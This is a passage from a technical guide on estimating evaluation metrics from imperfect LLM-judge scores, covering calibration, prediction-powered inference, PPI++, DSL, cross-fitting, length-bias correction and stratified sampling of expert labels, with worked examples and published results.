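Averaging the expert ratings at each judge score works with five scores and 200 labels, although only about ten of those labels are for answers that the judge scored 1. If the judge scores from 0 to 100, most scores will have one expert label or none, so the auditor also has to use labels from neighbouring scores.

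The simplest method is to fit a straight line. In the example, least squares gives a predicted expert rating of 0.30 + 0.74 × the judge's score, which is within 0.2 of the expert mean at every judge score. The average prediction over the collection is again 3.05. A least-squares line with an intercept has errors that average zero on the data used to fit it, so with a random subsample, even a strongly curved relation adds little error to the estimated overall mean.

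That protection disappears if the auditor chooses the answers some other way. Suppose the auditor sends experts 40 answers at each score and fits an unweighted line. In the example, the estimate changes only slightly, to 3.06, because the relation is nearly straight. But if the expert means were 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.5, the line would give 3.12 when the correct value is about 3.03. Weighting each answer by 1/π in the fit restores the protection.

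Chen and colleagues show that several newer estimators differ mainly in this choice of fit. Plain prediction-powered inference uses the judge's label unchanged, PPI++ multiplies it by one fitted number, and the RePPI variant fits a flexible model. With pass/fail labels, a line fits exactly because it only has to pass through two points. The flexible model can therefore improve on a line only when there are more than two grades.

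Isotonic regression requires only that a higher judge score never predict a lower expert rating, so the fit need not be a straight line. Where the data break that rule, the algorithm merges neighbouring scores. If ten answers with a judge score of 1 had an expert mean of 1.9 and twenty with a score of 2 had a mean of 1.6, both scores would get 1.7, the mean of all thirty. Merging keeps the subsample average unchanged, but it hides real reversals, such as when a judge gives its highest scores to padded answers that experts dislike. A spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, can follow such a reversal but needs more labels to do so reliably.

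Landesberg and Narayan combine the two. They fit a spline to the judge's score and the answer's length, rank the answers by the result, and then use isotonic regression to predict the expert labels from the ranks. They tested this on about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each answered by five systems, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. GPT-5 supplied the expert labels, so the results measure how well a weak model's scores predict a stronger model's and may not carry over to human experts.

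| Calibration | Typical error in a system's mean, on a 0–1 scale | Pairs of systems in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Isotonic on the score alone | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Spline on score and length, then isotonic | 0.026 | 94.4% |

Almost any calibration greatly improves the means. Adding length helped the ranking but made the means slightly worse. The error column excludes one deliberately bad system that the ranking column includes.

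Landesberg and Narayan also report that calibration's intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's on the Arena pairs, and that both methods had good coverage. They attribute the difference in width to Rogan–Gladen's division by J, which averaged 0.41, and to the information lost in turning a continuous score into a verdict. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of calibration, because with that J and a win rate near 50%, Tenenbein's estimate would have cut Rogan–Gladen's margin by a factor of about 2.4 using the same verdicts.

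The choice of fit also matters less if the auditor has already used the scores to select answers for expert rating. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that the best linear correction reduced mean squared error by only another 1 to 5% after sampling within ten score bins.

### Carrying the fitting error into the interval

A confidence interval for the mean calibrated score needs to include the error from the calibration itself. In the worked example, an ordinary interval computed from the 10,000 calibrated scores is 3.05 ± 0.016, which is far too narrow because the five expert means came from only 200 labels. If expert ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 among answers with the same judge score, the error in those five means contributes a margin of ±0.111, and the correct combined margin is ±0.112. The narrow interval would contain the true mean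 only about 22% of the time. Calibration is still worth doing, since the 200 expert ratings alone would give a margin of ±0.159. With calibration, the estimate is about as precise as one from 400 expert ratings.

*Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* makes adjusting the variance the last of the method's three steps, after fitting the calibration and running the analysis. Landesberg and Narayan compared ways to do it, with between 250 and 2,500 prompts and expert labels on 5% or 25% of them:

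| How the interval treats the calibration | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| As if it were exact | 15–52% |
| Refits it with one part of the subsample left out each time (jackknife) | 70–89% |
| Redraws the data 2,000 times, refits each time and corrects for leftover error | 93–99% |

The last method is a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, keeping each prompt's answers together, and takes the interval from the spread of the 2,000 recomputed means. The jackknife also measures spread, but it can't detect a calibration that is off in the same direction every time. Landesberg and Narayan therefore add back the average gap between expert labels and predictions on answers held out of the fit. This correction, which the next section develops, protects against a wrong calibration curve.

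### Comparing systems with one shared calibration

A calibration that gives the right overall average can still give badly wrong comparisons. Suppose two systems, A and B, each wrote half of the answers in the running example. The judge passes 71% of A's answers and 61% of B's. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70 for both systems, so its error is non-differential. Since J is 0.60, the 10-point gap in pass rates implies a true gap of 10/0.60, or 16.7 points. The auditor fits one calibration to the expert labels from both systems and uses it to replace every pass with 0.818 and every fail with 0.176.

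| | System A | System B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 71.0% | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| True pass rate | 68.3% | 51.7% | 16.7 |
| Shared calibration | 63.2% | 56.8% | 6.4 |

The calibrated gap is further from the truth than the raw one because a pass means something different for each system. A has more good answers, so when the judge passes one of its answers, experts agree 87% of the time, compared with 76% for B. The shared calibration uses 82% for both, which pulls both systems' estimates towards the overall average of 60%, though the estimate of that average is still correct. With non-differential error and pass/fail labels, a shared calibration retains only a fraction ρ² of the true gap, here 0.385 × 16.7 = 6.4. More expert labels won't fix this, because they only make the estimates of the same two averages more precise.

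The remedy is to include in the calibration any variable that the later analysis will compare. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* similarly recommends that nutrition researchers include all important covariates while guarding against overfitting. Here the auditor would fit f(Ŷ, system), which amounts to calibrating each system separately. That recovers the 16.7 points on average, but with 100 expert labels per system, the margin of error on the gap is about ±11 points.

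If the auditor could be sure that the judge's error rates were the same for both systems, dividing the raw gap by J would give a much more precise estimate. By the usual large-sample formula, the same 200 labels would then give a margin of about ±4.4 points. Rogan–Gladen used labels inefficiently for a single pass rate, but in a comparison the shared error rates partly cancel. However, a judge that overrates answers from its own model family violates this assumption, and the more precise interval is then centred on the wrong gap.

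Landesberg and Narayan test for such problems by fitting the calibration on one system and checking whether its errors average zero on another. They recommend 50 to 200 expert labels per system for this check, though their own test used more labels, which came from GPT-5 and covered a quarter of the answers. A calibration fitted on Llama 3.3 70B passed for a rerun of the same model, a version with a different prompt and a larger Llama model. It failed for a system instructed to be unhelpful, overstating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on coding problems, GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own programs also failed the check, with an average error of 0.065. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a check with 50 labels could easily miss a bias of 0.04 or 0.05. Its margin of error is ±0.055 if individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2.

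### Whether to adjust for length

Many judges prefer long answers. Whether correcting their scores for length helps depends on the data used to estimate the correction. If the auditor includes length in f(Ŷ, X), the correction is estimated from the expert labels, so answers lose credit for length only if experts rate long answers lower than short ones with the same judge score. Some evaluators instead try to remove length effects using only the judge's verdicts.

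Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this second approach can't work without an extra assumption. They consider a judge that compares pairs of answers, and model the chance that it prefers answer a to answer b as

σ( θa − θb + c·(xa − xb) + κ )

where σ converts a score into a probability, θ here is an answer's quality, x is its length, c is the judge's taste for length and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add δ·x to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from c. Every probability stays the same. If the judge favours a longer answer, the answer may be better or the judge may like length, and the two explanations fit the verdicts equally well. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real judge verdicts, where changing c and refitting the qualities made no difference to the fit. Nor did collecting 26 times as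 many comparisons.

Software will still return a value for c, because the usual Bayesian version of the model starts by assuming that quality and length are unrelated. It therefore attributes most of the correlation between the judge's preferences and length to bias. Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on answers designed to make that assumption true. They built the answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the ranking recovered 82% of the five best answers with the correction, up from 50% without it. Stronger judges such as GPT-5.1 found all five without the correction.

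On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, the same correction lowered recovery of the best summaries from 52% to 43%. Human scores also rose with length, so correcting for length removed real differences in quality. The result covers only 20 articles, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a second dataset, Nectar, showed a similar fall from 58% to 52%. Nectar's reference rankings come from GPT-4, which itself ranks detailed responses higher. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up, so auditors can't use a single cut-off to decide when to apply it.

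Expert labels show whether a judge's preference for longer answers is a bias. LLMBar is a benchmark of answer pairs with human verdicts, and in parts of it the worse answer looks better. On one such part, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while people preferred it 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues applied regression calibration to pairs by fitting a correction for length and formatting to the human verdicts. The judge's agreement with the human verdicts on held-out pairs rose from 58% to 86%. On the ordinary pairs, where people chose the longer answer about as often as the judge did, agreement went from 94% to 93%.

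Researchers can also use a few expert labels to decide whether to apply a correction that was fitted without them. Xu and colleagues apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more such comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in their tests, but even with 40 it applied a helpful one only 59% of the time. Another approach is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. The two are equal in quality by design, so any preference between them reflects the judge's taste for elaboration. Finding out whether the longer answers in a real collection are better still takes expert labels.

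Length may also be part of the reason one system is better than another. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) treats the medical version of this, a calibration variable that lies on the path from exposure to disease, as a special problem. To estimate the rating experts would give each system's actual answers, an auditor should average the predictions over the lengths of that system's answers. Using the same length for both systems would instead estimate how they compare at equal length, and would remove any credit a system earned by explaining more.

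## Estimators that rely on random sampling, not on the judge

A calibration curve can have the wrong shape or leave out something that matters, such as which system wrote the answer, without the auditor noticing. A method from survey sampling makes the final estimate right on average even then. The auditor predicts an expert label for every answer and averages the predictions, then uses the validation subsample to estimate and correct the error in that average. This works for any judge because the auditor chose at random which answers the experts read.

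### A prediction for every answer, plus a correction

Each answer i has a prediction, fᵢ. The simplest prediction is the judge label, and in the running example these labels average 0.66 over the 10,000 answers. For each of the 200 expert-labelled answers, the auditor knows the residual, Yᵢ − fᵢ. This is −1 for the 24 wrong passes, +1 for the 12 wrong failures and 0 for the other 164 answers. The average residual is therefore −12/200, or −0.06. Adding the two averages gives 0.60.

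The general formula allows each answer its own chance πᵢ of going to an expert:

θ̂ = (1/N)·Σ fᵢ + (1/N)·Σ Rᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ

Both sums run over all N answers. Rᵢ is 1 if an expert labelled answer i and 0 otherwise, so answers without an expert label drop out of the second sum. Dividing by πᵢ is the Horvitz–Thompson weighting. In the example, each labelled answer represents 50 answers, so the 12 extra wrong passes in the subsample represent 600 in the collection, or 6% of it.

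### Why a wrong prediction leaves the estimate unbiased

Treat the answers, their predictions and the labels that experts would give them as fixed. Chance then enters only through Rᵢ, which equals 1 with probability πᵢ and so has an average value of πᵢ. Over all the subsamples that the auditor could have drawn, the average estimate is

E[θ̂] = (1/N)·Σ fᵢ + (1/N)·Σ (πᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ) = (1/N)·Σ Yᵢ = θ

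The predictions cancel, so the average estimate is still θ even if the judge favours long answers or its own model family. The proof requires the auditor to know every πᵢ. Every πᵢ must also be above zero, because the judge's errors can't be corrected on answers that experts had no chance of seeing. Finally, the predictions must not depend on which answers the auditor draws.

A bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. If someone reversed all the judge's verdicts by mistake, the predictions would average 0.34 and the residuals +0.26, which again add up to 0.60. But the margin of error would be about ±12 points, compared with ±6.8 from the 200 expert labels alone.

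### Predictions learned from the expert labels

An auditor who fits f to the 200 expert labels breaks the last of those conditions. If f is flexible enough to memorise all 200, its residuals on them are zero, so the correction is zero and the auditor reports the model's uncorrected average with an interval that is far too narrow. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this reuse of training data double-dipping. When they did it in an analysis of house prices predicted from satellite images, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

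Cross-fitting avoids the problem without setting any labels aside. The auditor splits the 10,000 answers at random into, say, five groups of 2,000, each with about 40 expert labels. To make predictions for the first group, the auditor fits f on the roughly 160 expert labels in the other four. The auditor then computes residuals on the first group's 40 labels and repeats the procedure for each group. The predictions for a group don't depend on that group's expert labels, so they can be treated as fixed in advance and the proof applies.

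Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found cross-fitting consistently more powerful than using some of the labels only for training and the rest only for correction. Its intervals also varied less in width. However, cross-fitting protects only the steps that the auditor repeats inside each group. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 expert labels and then uses the same labels for the correction, cross-fitting does not protect against that reuse.

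Very simple fits hardly need any of this. Tenenbein's estimate learns only two averages from the 200 labels, too few to memorise much.

### One formula under several names

Several research fields have arrived at this estimator, and their versions differ mainly in the choice of f.

| Method | Prediction f |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | Zero for every answer |
| Difference estimator (surveys); PPI | The judge label, unchanged |
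| Regression estimator (surveys); PPI++ | The judge label times a fitted weight |
| Augmented inverse-probability weighting | The estimated mean expert label, given what is known about the answer |
| Design-based supervised learning (DSL) | The same, from a flexible model with cross-fitting |

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that their estimator of a mean is the survey difference estimator. Song and colleagues match PPI++ to the generalised regression estimator, another survey method. The newer work treats the prediction as a black box and extends the correction beyond averages and totals, which were survey statisticians' main concern.

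Augmented inverse-probability weighting comes from a 1994 paper by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao on regression with missing data. In medical studies, patients miss appointments and records go astray, so researchers often have to estimate each person's chance of having a measurement. If they use an estimate π̂ᵢ when the true chance is πᵢ, the same algebra as before gives the bias:

E[θ̂] − θ = (1/N)·Σ (1 − πᵢ/π̂ᵢ)(fᵢ − Yᵢ)

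Each term in the bias multiplies an error in the chance of labelling by an error in the prediction. The bias disappears if the first error is zero. It also disappears if the predictions are right on average among answers with the same known features, provided that the chance of labelling depends only on those features. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. An auditor who drew the subsample knows each answer's chance of being labelled, so the first error is zero and the estimator is unbiased however wrong the predictions are.

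That security can be lost when an answer's chance of being labelled depends on its quality. Suppose the auditor sends out extra answers and experts label only the ones they find easy, which makes them twice as likely to label a good answer as a bad one. Of the 200 labels that come back, 150 are for good answers and 50 for bad ones. At its usual error rates, the judge wrongly fails 15 of the good answers and wrongly passes 15 of the bad ones. These errors cancel, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 66%. The expert labels alone would do worse, giving 75%. Song and colleagues likewise found that every method they tried on their house-price data was biased when the chance of having a label depended on the unseen outcome.

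### How much weight to give the judge

PPI takes the judge label at face value, which is often not the best use of it. When every answer has the same π, a version with a weight λ on the judge label can be written as

θ̂ = (expert mean) + λ × (judge's mean on all N answers − judge's mean on the n labelled ones)

If the judge passes a larger share of the whole collection than of the subsample, the subsample probably has too few good answers, so the estimate should be higher than the expert mean. The weight λ determines how much higher. Using expert labels alone corresponds to λ = 0, and PPI to λ = 1. Rogan–Gladen belongs to the same family, with λ = 1/J, because applying it to the judge's pass rate on the subsample returns exactly the expert mean.

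The variance is lowest when λ equals the covariance of Y and Ŷ divided by the variance of Ŷ, which is the slope from regressing expert labels on judge labels. For a pass/fail judge, this slope is the share of good answers among the answers it passes minus the share among the answers it fails, or 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 in the example. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) estimates this λ from the data. Its formula also divides by 1 + n/N because it averages the judge's labels over a separate set of unlabelled items. In the example, this would lower λ only to 0.63.

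The 95% margin for PPI is 1.96 × √(0.1764/200 + 0.2244/10,000), or about ±5.9 points, where 0.1764 is the variance of the residuals and 0.2244 is the variance of the judge labels. The table compares it with the other choices. The last column is for a weaker judge, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.60.

| Method | λ in the example | Margin in the example | Margin with the weaker judge |
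|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| PPI++ or Tenenbein | 0.64 | ±5.4 | ±6.2 |
| PPI | 1 | ±5.9 | ±7.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | ±8.7 | ±15.4 |

With the weaker judge, PPI is less precise than using the expert labels alone. When judge labels are plentiful, this happens whenever the best weight is below one half, because PPI's weight (λ = 1) is then further from the best weight than ignoring the judge (λ = 0) would be. PPI++ estimates the best weight from the data, so in large samples it is never less precise than the expert labels alone. With few expert labels, the estimated weight is noisy and this guarantee can fail.

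Simulations of continuous labels in the PPI++ paper show the same pattern. The predictions were the true labels plus random noise. When the noise varied as much as the labels, PPI did no better than the labels alone. The best weight was then about one half, which halves the variance according to the formula. With twice as much noise, PPI's intervals would be about twice as wide as those from the labels alone, while PPI++ would still improve slightly on the labels alone.

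Chen and colleagues proved a general ordering for pass/fail labels. Tuned PPI++ and maximum likelihood both reach the efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance that any regular estimator can achieve from these data without further assumptions. PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last. This follows from the formula with λ, because the variance is a U-shaped curve in λ whose lowest point is between 0 and 1 for any judge better than guessing, and 1/J (Rogan–Gladen) is always further from that point than 1 (PPI) is. Where the expert labels alone rank depends on the judge.

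In simulations with 2,000 items and judges that were 60% to 80% accurate, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. With the 60% accurate judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The Chatbot Arena test described earlier used 10% of the human votes on each of three pairs of models as expert labels. Over 1,000 random splits, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, the three methods ranked in the same order by interval width.

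| Method | Average width of 90% intervals, on a 0–1 scale | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | Close to 90% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

The judges' raw win rates had intervals whose coverage ranged from almost 100%, where the judge's errors happened to cancel, down to zero.

PPI++ clearly beats the other corrections here, but the judges may not have helped at all. Chen and colleagues did not report intervals from the human votes alone. The three pairs had 414 to 494 votes each, so 10% is 41 to 49 votes. For that many votes and a win rate near one half, the usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best intervals in the table.

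The ordering also assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the judged ones. Rogan–Gladen does not need this assumption if the judge's error rates stay the same. Chen and colleagues say in their plain-language summary that the calibration-based approach is "often, though not always" more reliable.

### Why scores can need more than one weight

A single weight is enough for pass/fail labels because, as with calibration, a straight line always fits two points exactly. With three or more scores, a straight line may not fit. Every choice of f still gives an unbiased estimate, but the variance is lowest when f is the mean expert rating at each judge score.

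Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gave scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The mean expert rating was 1 at the first score, 2 at the second, and between 3 and 9 at the third, depending on the simulation. Individual ratings had a variance of 1 around each mean. When the third mean was 3, expert ratings rose linearly with the judge's score and all the methods did equally well. When it was 9, the ratings had a total variance of 13.7. Subtracting the judge's score, as PPI does, leaves a variance of 9. Subtracting the best straight-line fit, which matches PPI++, leaves 3, and subtracting a separate mean for each score leaves 1. With plentiful judge labels, PPI++ intervals would therefore be about 1.7 times as wide as the best possible ones. All of these methods had about the right coverage.

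Most judges are probably less extreme. In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 5, the mean expert rating rose almost in a straight line with the judge's score. Plain PPI would give a margin of about ±0.120 there, compared with ±0.112 if the auditor first replaced each judge score with the mean expert rating for that score, and ±0.159 from the expert ratings alone.

The same correction works for the share of answers that experts would rate 5, which an auditor can't get by counting calibrated scores. The auditor takes the share of all answers that the judge rated 5, adds the experts' share of 5s in the subsample, and subtracts the judge's share of 5s in that same subsample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues use this approach for medians and other quantiles, correcting the share of items below each candidate value.

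### Tests on text classification

Political scientists often need to know what share of a set of documents has some property, such as containing hate speech. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced DSL for such work in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* and tested it on 18 datasets. For 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2 and 100 expert labels per dataset. The datasets they report in most detail had about 500 documents each. Five of those appear below, with results averaged over categories where a task had more than two categories.

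| Task | Model accuracy | Bias of raw share, in points | Coverage, raw share | Coverage, DSL | Typical error, expert labels alone | Typical error, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Figurative language | 64.0% | 5.5 | 41.2% | 94.3% | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 0.0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
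| Hate speech | 35.9% | 9.8 | 17.4% | 94.1% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Ziems and colleagues had suggested that 70% accuracy may be enough to use a model's labels directly in some lower-stakes or aggregate analyses. On the misinformation task, the model was 78% accurate, yet the 95% intervals computed from its labels almost never contained the true share.

DSL removed the bias everywhere, but the gain in precision was modest. Judging by the errors, using the model's labels for misinformation helped about as much as adding 35 expert labels to the original 100. For toxicity, it helped about as much as adding four. Egami and colleagues also tried using a fitted model's predictions without the correction. The typical errors were about as small as DSL's, but coverage was often a little too low, between 91% and 95% on the tasks they detail. They say this simpler method may be preferable if only the size of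 the error matters.

It is less clear which correction works best with few labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL with PPI at sample sizes common in applied research and found a trade-off between bias and variance. The large-sample proofs don't show which method is preferable at those sizes.

### Regression coefficients

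An auditor may also want to know how the pass rate changes with the length of the question or the system that answered it. DSL handles this by giving every answer a pseudo-outcome:

Ỹᵢ = fᵢ + Rᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ

The auditor then runs the regression on the pseudo-outcomes as if they were expert labels. In the running example, with the judge label as f, most pseudo-outcomes are the judge's 0 or 1. Where an expert caught an error, a wrong pass becomes 1 − 50 = −49 and a wrong failure becomes 0 + 50 = 50. These numbers are useless as labels for single answers, but over all 10,000 answers the pseudo-outcomes add up to 6,600 − 24 × 50 + 12 × 50 = 6,000, or 60%. Each pseudo-outcome equals the expert label on average over possible draws, so any weighted sum of them with fixed weights is unbiased, including the slope in a linear regression.

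Adding each system's own mean residual also corrects the earlier comparison of systems A and B, where the shared calibration shrank a true gap of 16.7 points to 6.4. Experts would rate A's answers 5.1 points higher on average than the shared calibration predicts, and B's 5.1 points lower, so the correction restores the missing 10.3 points. The margin of error stays at about ±11 points, as with separate calibrations.

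For logistic regression, the auditor puts the pseudo-outcomes into the equation the coefficients must satisfy. With equal π and the same predictions, plain PPI solves the same equation. The original PPI method found intervals by testing a grid of candidate values, which is impractical beyond two or three coefficients. PPI++ computes one estimate and its standard errors directly.

Highly accurate labels can still need correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced regression intervals with only 40% coverage. Their 18th dataset was a collection of US Congress bills that human coders had sorted by topic. The researchers used GPT-3 labels to study how three traits of a bill's sponsor, including party, related to whether the bill concerned the economy. Across 500 simulated samples of 10,000 bills, the only methods with proper coverage were DSL and using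 expert labels alone. When half the bills were about the economy, DSL's typical error was 14% lower than with expert labels alone. With five worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, the reduction was 31%.

Several judges can contribute to the same regression. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits the regression to the expert labels in the subsample, then fits it to each judge's labels twice, once on the subsample and once on all items. The difference between a judge's two sets of coefficients shows how unrepresentative the subsample happened to be, and the method adjusts the expert-label coefficients accordingly. As with PPI++, weights determine the size of the adjustment.

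But the number of weights grows quickly. A regression with 11 coefficients and ten judges needs 1,210. In simulations with about 150 expert labels, adding judges first improved the basic method and then made it worse. A version called SPI+ uses the lasso, a regression technique that sets weak weights to zero. It had the lowest error with four to ten judges, even though one judge always guessed at random. Another version, SPI++, also chooses which items experts label. It helped most when only about 10% of the items were positive.

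### Precision@K and other ranking metrics

Developers often measure search engines by Precision@K, the share of the top K results that are relevant to the query. Experts and judges label individual results, but Precision@K is calculated for each query. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extends PPI++ to this case by treating the query as the sampled item. Experts check all K results for each of the n labelled queries. The residual for each query is the Precision@K from the experts' labels minus a weighted version of the Precision@K from the judge's labels.

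The judge in their experiments gives each result a verdict and a confidence phrase such as "Highly Likely", which they convert to a probability of relevance. To get the judge's expected precision for a query, they multiply the precision of each possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results by that pattern's probability, then add up the products. Only the top K results affect the metric, so they need to list only 2^K patterns, or 16 for K = 4. Listing every pattern over a catalogue of millions of products would be impossible.

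Expected Precision@K can be calculated without going through the 16 possible combinations of relevant and irrelevant results for four items, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If the judge gives four results probabilities of relevance of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected precision is their mean, 0.65. For the same reason, the calculation doesn't need to assume that results are relevant independently of one another, an assumption that *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) lists as a limitation. The combinations and the independence assumption would both matter for a metric such as whether at least one of the top K results is relevant.

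Divekar and Majumder tested the method on ESCI, a public set of shopping queries with human relevance labels. With 30 labelled queries, the standard error of Precision@4 was 4.45 points from the human labels alone. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries, which cost $946, reduced it to 3.50, about the same as using 48 labelled queries without the judge. Claude 3 Haiku's judgments cost $79 and reduced the standard error to 3.86. Most of the judgments were unnecessary, because the sampling error in the judge's average is already small at 3,000 queries compared with the error from 30 human-labelled ones.

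These figures are shaky, though. A second table in the paper gives a standard error of 4.45 for Sonnet with the same 30 labels and 60,000 queries, which is no improvement. The researchers drew only 50 labelled samples to compute the sampling distributions they plot, and a standard error estimated from 50 draws is uncertain by about 10%. They also fitted an isotonic calibration of the judge's scores on the same labelled queries they used for the correction, and they describe no cross-fitting. The judge's scores take only about a dozen values, which limits the overfitting.

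They then used the method at Amazon to choose between two ways of rewriting shoppers' queries in India, many of which mix Hindi and English. Experts labelled results for 100 queries in two hours, and Sonnet judged 8,400 more. The paper reports that the method correctly predicted the winner, which raised daily sales by 4.07% in a live test, compared with 1.74% for the other version. But the estimates for the two versions were nearly tied. Across three values of K, each with a strict and a loose definition of relevance, the corrected estimates rank the eventual winner higher in three of the six cases. Estimates from the 100 expert-labelled queries alone rank it higher in all six.

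## Choosing which items the experts label

The design-based correction works with any inclusion probabilities, as long as the auditor knows them and none is zero. So far every answer in the running example has had the same probability, 0.02. But the auditor sees all the judge's verdicts before sending any answers to experts, and may want to use the 200 expert labels where the judge is most likely to be wrong. This can make the estimate more precise, though often only slightly, and some ways of choosing the answers ruin the estimate.

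### Why hand-picking hard items breaks the correction

Suppose a second AI judge reads the same 10,000 answers and disagrees with the first on 2,000 of them. The first judge's errors are more common among these disputed answers:

| | Answers | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | −0.20 |
| Undisputed | 8,000 | 400 | 200 | −0.025 |
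| All | 10,000 | 1,200 | 600 | −0.06 |

If the experts label only answers on which the two judges disagree, the auditor can't estimate the mistakes that both judges make, however many answers the experts read. Suppose the auditor sends the experts 200 disputed answers, to avoid paying them to read answers on which the judges agree. The average residual in that sample is about −0.20, so the corrected pass rate is 0.66 − 0.20, or 46%. The true rate is 60%, so the judge's raw 66% was closer. Applying the correction only to the disputed fifth of the collection gives 62%, which is better but still too high, because the mistakes that both judges make remain uncorrected.

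The auditor can fix this by giving undisputed answers a smaller chance of selection instead of none. Suppose the auditor randomly draws 80 of the 2,000 disputed answers and 120 of the 8,000 undisputed ones. The inclusion probabilities are 0.04 and 0.015, so each labelled answer represents 25 answers in the first group and about 67 in the second. On average, the 80 disputed answers include 16 more wrong passes than wrong failures, and the 120 undisputed ones include 3 more. After weighting, these differences are 400 and 200 answers, or 6% of the collection, which lowers the estimated pass rate from 66% to 60%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 56.5%.

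With the weights, acting on the auditor's hunch about disputed answers gives a variance about 23% lower than that of plain PPI with a simple random sample of 200.

The selection probabilities are often unknown because answers were chosen after users complained about them or a reviewer found them interesting. Labels on such answers can still show how a judge fails, and they can also be used in the estimate if experts have labelled every answer of that kind. For example, the auditor can put all the answers that drew complaints in a group with π = 1 and sample at random from the rest.

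### Proportional sampling within judge-score groups

Stratification means dividing a collection into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. The simplest version takes the same fraction of every group. In the running example, the judge passed 6,600 answers and failed 3,400, so the auditor, sampling 2% of each group, draws 132 passed answers and 68 failed ones.

A simple random sample would contain 132 of the judge's passes on average, but the actual number would typically differ by about seven. That difference shifts the estimate, because experts pass 82% of the answers that the judge passed and only 18% of those it failed. Fixing the number of judge passes and failures in the sample removes this error, leaving only the variation within each group. Expert labels have a variance of 0.149 among the judge's passes and 0.145 among its failures, for a weighted average of 0.148,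 compared with 0.24 in the whole collection. The resulting margin of error is ±5.4 points.

That is the same margin as PPI++ and Tenenbein's estimate gave with a simple random sample. Those methods correct for an unrepresentative mix of passes and failures after the draw, while proportional sampling prevents it beforehand. With proportional sampling, the estimate is just the average of the 200 expert labels. Adding the correction would not change it, because every answer within a group has the same judge label.

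When scores are on a finer scale, each group can be a range of scores. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, tested this on two collections of school essays that people had already scored in full. One came from a randomised trial of a literacy programme (5,294 essays) and the other from a public set of persuasive writing (25,996). ChatGPT scored every essay, and the researchers used human scores for only 30% of them. They grouped the trial essays by ChatGPT's score, and the persuasive essays by score and length. The table shows the variance of each estimate divided by the variance when people score every essay.

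| Method | Literacy trial | Persuasive essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores alone, simple random sample | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| ChatGPT's scores plus correction, simple random sample | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| The same, proportional sampling | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| The same, Neyman allocation | 2.35 | 1.88 |

These figures come from one draw per method, but the pattern held across 20 repeated draws, in which proportional sampling reduced the variance by a little over a fifth compared with simple random sampling. The groups helped because ChatGPT's leniency grew with its scores. In the trial's control group, it overrated the lowest quarter by 0.46 points on average and the highest by 1.75. Mozer and colleagues prove that the gain from proportional sampling depends on how much the average residual differs between groups.

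However, their correction gives the judge's score full weight, as plain PPI does. Given the reported correlation of 0.61 between ChatGPT's scores and the human ones, tuning that weight alone would have lowered the trial's 2.91 to about 2.5, achieving nearly all of the gain from stratifying. For the persuasive essays, tuning would have reached only about 2.3. Those essays were also grouped by length, and ChatGPT overrated short essays more than long ones at every score level.

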